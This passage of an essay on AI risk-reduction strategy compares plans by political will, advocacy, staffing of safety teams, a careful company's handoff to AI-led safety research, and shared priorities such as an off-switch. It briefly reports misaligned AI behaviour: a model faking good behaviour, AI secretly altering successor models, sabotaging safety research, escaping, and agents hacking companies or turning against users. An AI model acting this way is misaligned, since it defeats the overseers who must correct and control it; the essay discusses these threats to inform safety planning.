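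Greenblatt's figures give a rough estimate of how much risk falls as political will rises. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers overall risk by 0.38 points on his original numbers and 0.26 on the revised ones. Moving a point from Plan E to Plan D lowers it by 0.30, if his figure for Plan E still stands. So getting a small safety team into a leading company that has none may reduce risk about as much as an equal shift towards a treaty, and it is surely much easier.

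The table understates the campaign's value by leaving out partial success. Suppose the campaign also has a 25 percent chance of producing a weaker deal that cuts the risk by eight points. Its average risk reduction then rises to 1.76 points, which beats the cheap safeguards even with only a 2 percent chance of the full agreement.

### Whether people can raise political will on purpose

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, works out one version of Plan A in detail. Greenblatt was among the contributors. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this as an arms control deal that lets each country take its time without worrying that the other is cutting corners. Thomas Larsen, an author of *AI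 2040*, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

Plan A is a recommendation rather than a prediction, as Rodriguez and Cox (2026) note in introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo from the project. Greenblatt thinks the plan is unlikely to happen but still worth pushing for, partly because a half-finished version would help. In comments collected by Zvi in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he says that verification and very strong transparency would help a lot by themselves.

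Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, because he expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut AI development down, which the scenario calls Plan S. Campaigning for Plan A may therefore also help MIRI's cause. The scenario expresses sympathy for a shutdown but argues that the agreement to stop would be unstable.

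The head of CeSIA objects that Greenblatt's framework treats political will as fixed, though people could work to change it. Many officials have apparently never discussed losing control of AI. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation, about 7 percent raised concerns about loss of control, and under 1 percent discussed those concerns in terms of extinction or human disempowerment. In Canada, one employee of the campaign group ControlAI brought together members of parliament from several parties, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed.

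This shows that there is plenty of room for advocacy, but hearings are still far from a treaty. The essay cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that one meeting with a minister's adviser would achieve almost nothing. It recommends having many independent people repeat the message. The writer runs an organisation that does this work, and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

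Campaigners could instead wait for an incident to persuade people, but the essay argues that an incident changes policy only if people already know what it would mean. Many safety researchers had expected to treat a model that faked good behaviour as an obvious reason to stop. When Anthropic published evidence of this, experts were arguing within days about whether it counted. Events in autumn 2026 give more support to waiting, because calls for strict rules grew after AI agents hacked other companies. However, earlier campaigns may have prepared people to take the attacks seriously.

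Advocacy can also backfire. Richard Ngo has warned that raising the alarm without concrete proposals may lead people to race to build AI or to found new AI companies. The policy writer Dean Ball worries that governments will act too early and lock in bad rules. CeSIA's head replies that this danger is small compared with a takeover risk of about 50 percent. Someone who puts the takeover risk at 2 percent has much better reason to share Ball's worry.

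### What different people can do

A safety researcher at a careless company is in Plan D. Cheap monitoring is a good start, and the researcher may also be able to influence the chief executive, who can get a meeting with a head of state far more easily than most campaigners can. CeSIA's head suggests that employees sign statements, object on the record when the company weakens a promise, or resign publicly. Judging by the resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, resigning publicly can attract a lot of attention. But an employee can do it only once, and it leaves the company with one fewer person who is concerned about safety.

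Karnofsky has reasons besides the effect on recruitment for his rule of thumb that eight or nine out of ten safety-minded people should join the most responsible company. He told 80,000 Hours that people often do better work among like-minded colleagues, and that those who went where they seemed more needed have tended to be disappointed. He suggests that people ask themselves where they fall in that split, or even choose at random. His interviewer would first make sure that every company had a few people who could raise concerns.

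The two ideas are compatible if there are enough people. Out of 200 people, Karnofsky's rule leaves 20 to 40 for the less responsible companies. If there are four such companies, each gets five to ten people, close to the number in Shlegeris's scenario. With only 50 people, each would get one or two, and the case for sending more people to careless companies would be stronger. Karnofsky's rule also benefits his employer if applicants consider that company the most responsible.

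A careful company's hardest decision is when to use its lead over competitors. An alignment roadmap published with the *AI 2040* scenario is mainly about this decision. It assumes Plan C, which allows much less time than Plan A, as a co-author explains in a discussion of the scenario. The roadmap's default advice is to keep advancing AI until it is just capable enough to take over the safety research, then pause and work on making that handoff safe.

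Suppose the company can pause for six months. If AI triples the speed of safety research, the pause produces 18 months' worth of work. If the company waits until AI speeds up the research tenfold, it gets 60 months' worth. But the stronger AI is more dangerous to use and might sabotage the research. The company also has to keep part of its lead for after the handoff to AIs, which will need time to make their own successors safe.

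The roadmap ranks the ways a misaligned AI could do damage before the handoff. The worst is secretly altering future models to share its aims, followed by sabotaging safety research, gaining political influence and escaping. Shlegeris's definition of a very cautious developer used the chance of escape, so a company could meet that standard and still miss the two worst dangers. According to the roadmap, an AI takeover is arguably the most likely result even if a company follows the plan. A careful company should therefore use some of its influence to get governments to secure more time.

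Outside research groups can build safeguards for every company to use, though they can't install them. CeSIA's head would like a shared library of filters and other safeguards that Mistral or a Chinese developer could adopt with little work. More than a year after Anthropic described its classifiers, nobody had released a ready-made version, so small teams at different companies may be repeating the same work. Outside groups can also demonstrate misalignment. CeSIA's head uses one such demonstration, a paper on AI agents that turn against their users' interests, in every presentation to policymakers.

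A funder can pay both for safeguards that suit Plan D and for the preparation that Plan A would need. CeSIA's head says American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, based on an estimate of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates. The essay recommends a ratio of one to one, or even three advocates per researcher. Reaching one to one without hiring anyone would mean moving about 73 people from research to advocacy. That is a large change to base on a ratio, which doesn't measure how much an additional advocate would achieve. A cautious funder could pay for 10 or 20 more advocates, preferably at institutions nobody has approached, and see what they achieve.

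Regulation raises the safety budget of every company it covers. SaferAI gave Anthropic the highest score of any company, 35 percent, but a company that adopted the best practices from across the industry would score 59 percent. Regulators could require many of these existing practices. A score of 59 percent is still well short of full marks, and a score for good practice doesn't measure risk. Regulators also need to understand why they are asking for a measure, or they will struggle to defend it once it becomes inconvenient.

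### Priorities that suit several views

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, looks for work that helps, or at least does little harm, whichever side is right. Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, lists eleven priorities:

1. Speed up alignment and control research before AI speeds up AI development.
2. Have third parties test what AI can do, and track large amounts of computing power.
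3. Agree on red lines and plan emergency responses, including an off-switch.
4. Work out how an international slowdown would operate.
5. Keep any one person, company or country from dominating.
6. Make frontier models harder to steal.
7. Prevent the worst engineered pandemics.
8. Prepare for later questions, such as how to treat digital minds.
9. Prepare to use AI for all of this work.
10. Tell more people about the risks and train them to help.
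11. Improve the list.

Todd thinks a complete and indefinite pause may be neither feasible nor desirable. But taking one extra year when AI begins to accelerate its own development could reduce the risk a lot with little downside, and it would be easier to agree on.

Todd's list and the roadmap agree on alignment and control research, security, using AI to do safety work, and buying time. The first two were also among the four areas in Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* in 2023. Karnofsky also included a successful and careful AI company, which isn't one of Todd's priorities, though the whole roadmap depends on such a company being in the lead. The roadmap gives less attention to pandemic defences, because a company with a few months' lead has little time to strengthen the rest of the world.

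This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Todd built the list from points that the people he most respects agree on, so it was likely to match what other safety researchers recommend.

*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* makes a separate argument for working on several things at once. It criticises plans that fail if any one of their assumptions is wrong, and counts eight such assumptions in Google's 2025 safety plan. If the assumptions were independent and each had a 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that all eight held would be 43 percent. With three independent approaches, each with a 50 percent chance of being enough, the chance that at least one worked would be 87.5 percent.

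Real approaches are less independent than that. Most of Todd's priorities need companies or governments to act, so a lack of political will could make many of them fail at once. Alignment research and some pandemic defences depend less on political will, because a funder can pay for them directly.

The off-switch may have the widest appeal. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that people who disagree about whether to halt AI should still want humanity to be able to. Supporters of basic measures could use it in an emergency, and supporters of high assurance could use it to enforce a limit on risk. It would be hard to set up, though. Governments would need to know where the powerful chips are and have a way to shut them down, and companies that don't want to slow down would have good reason to oppose it.
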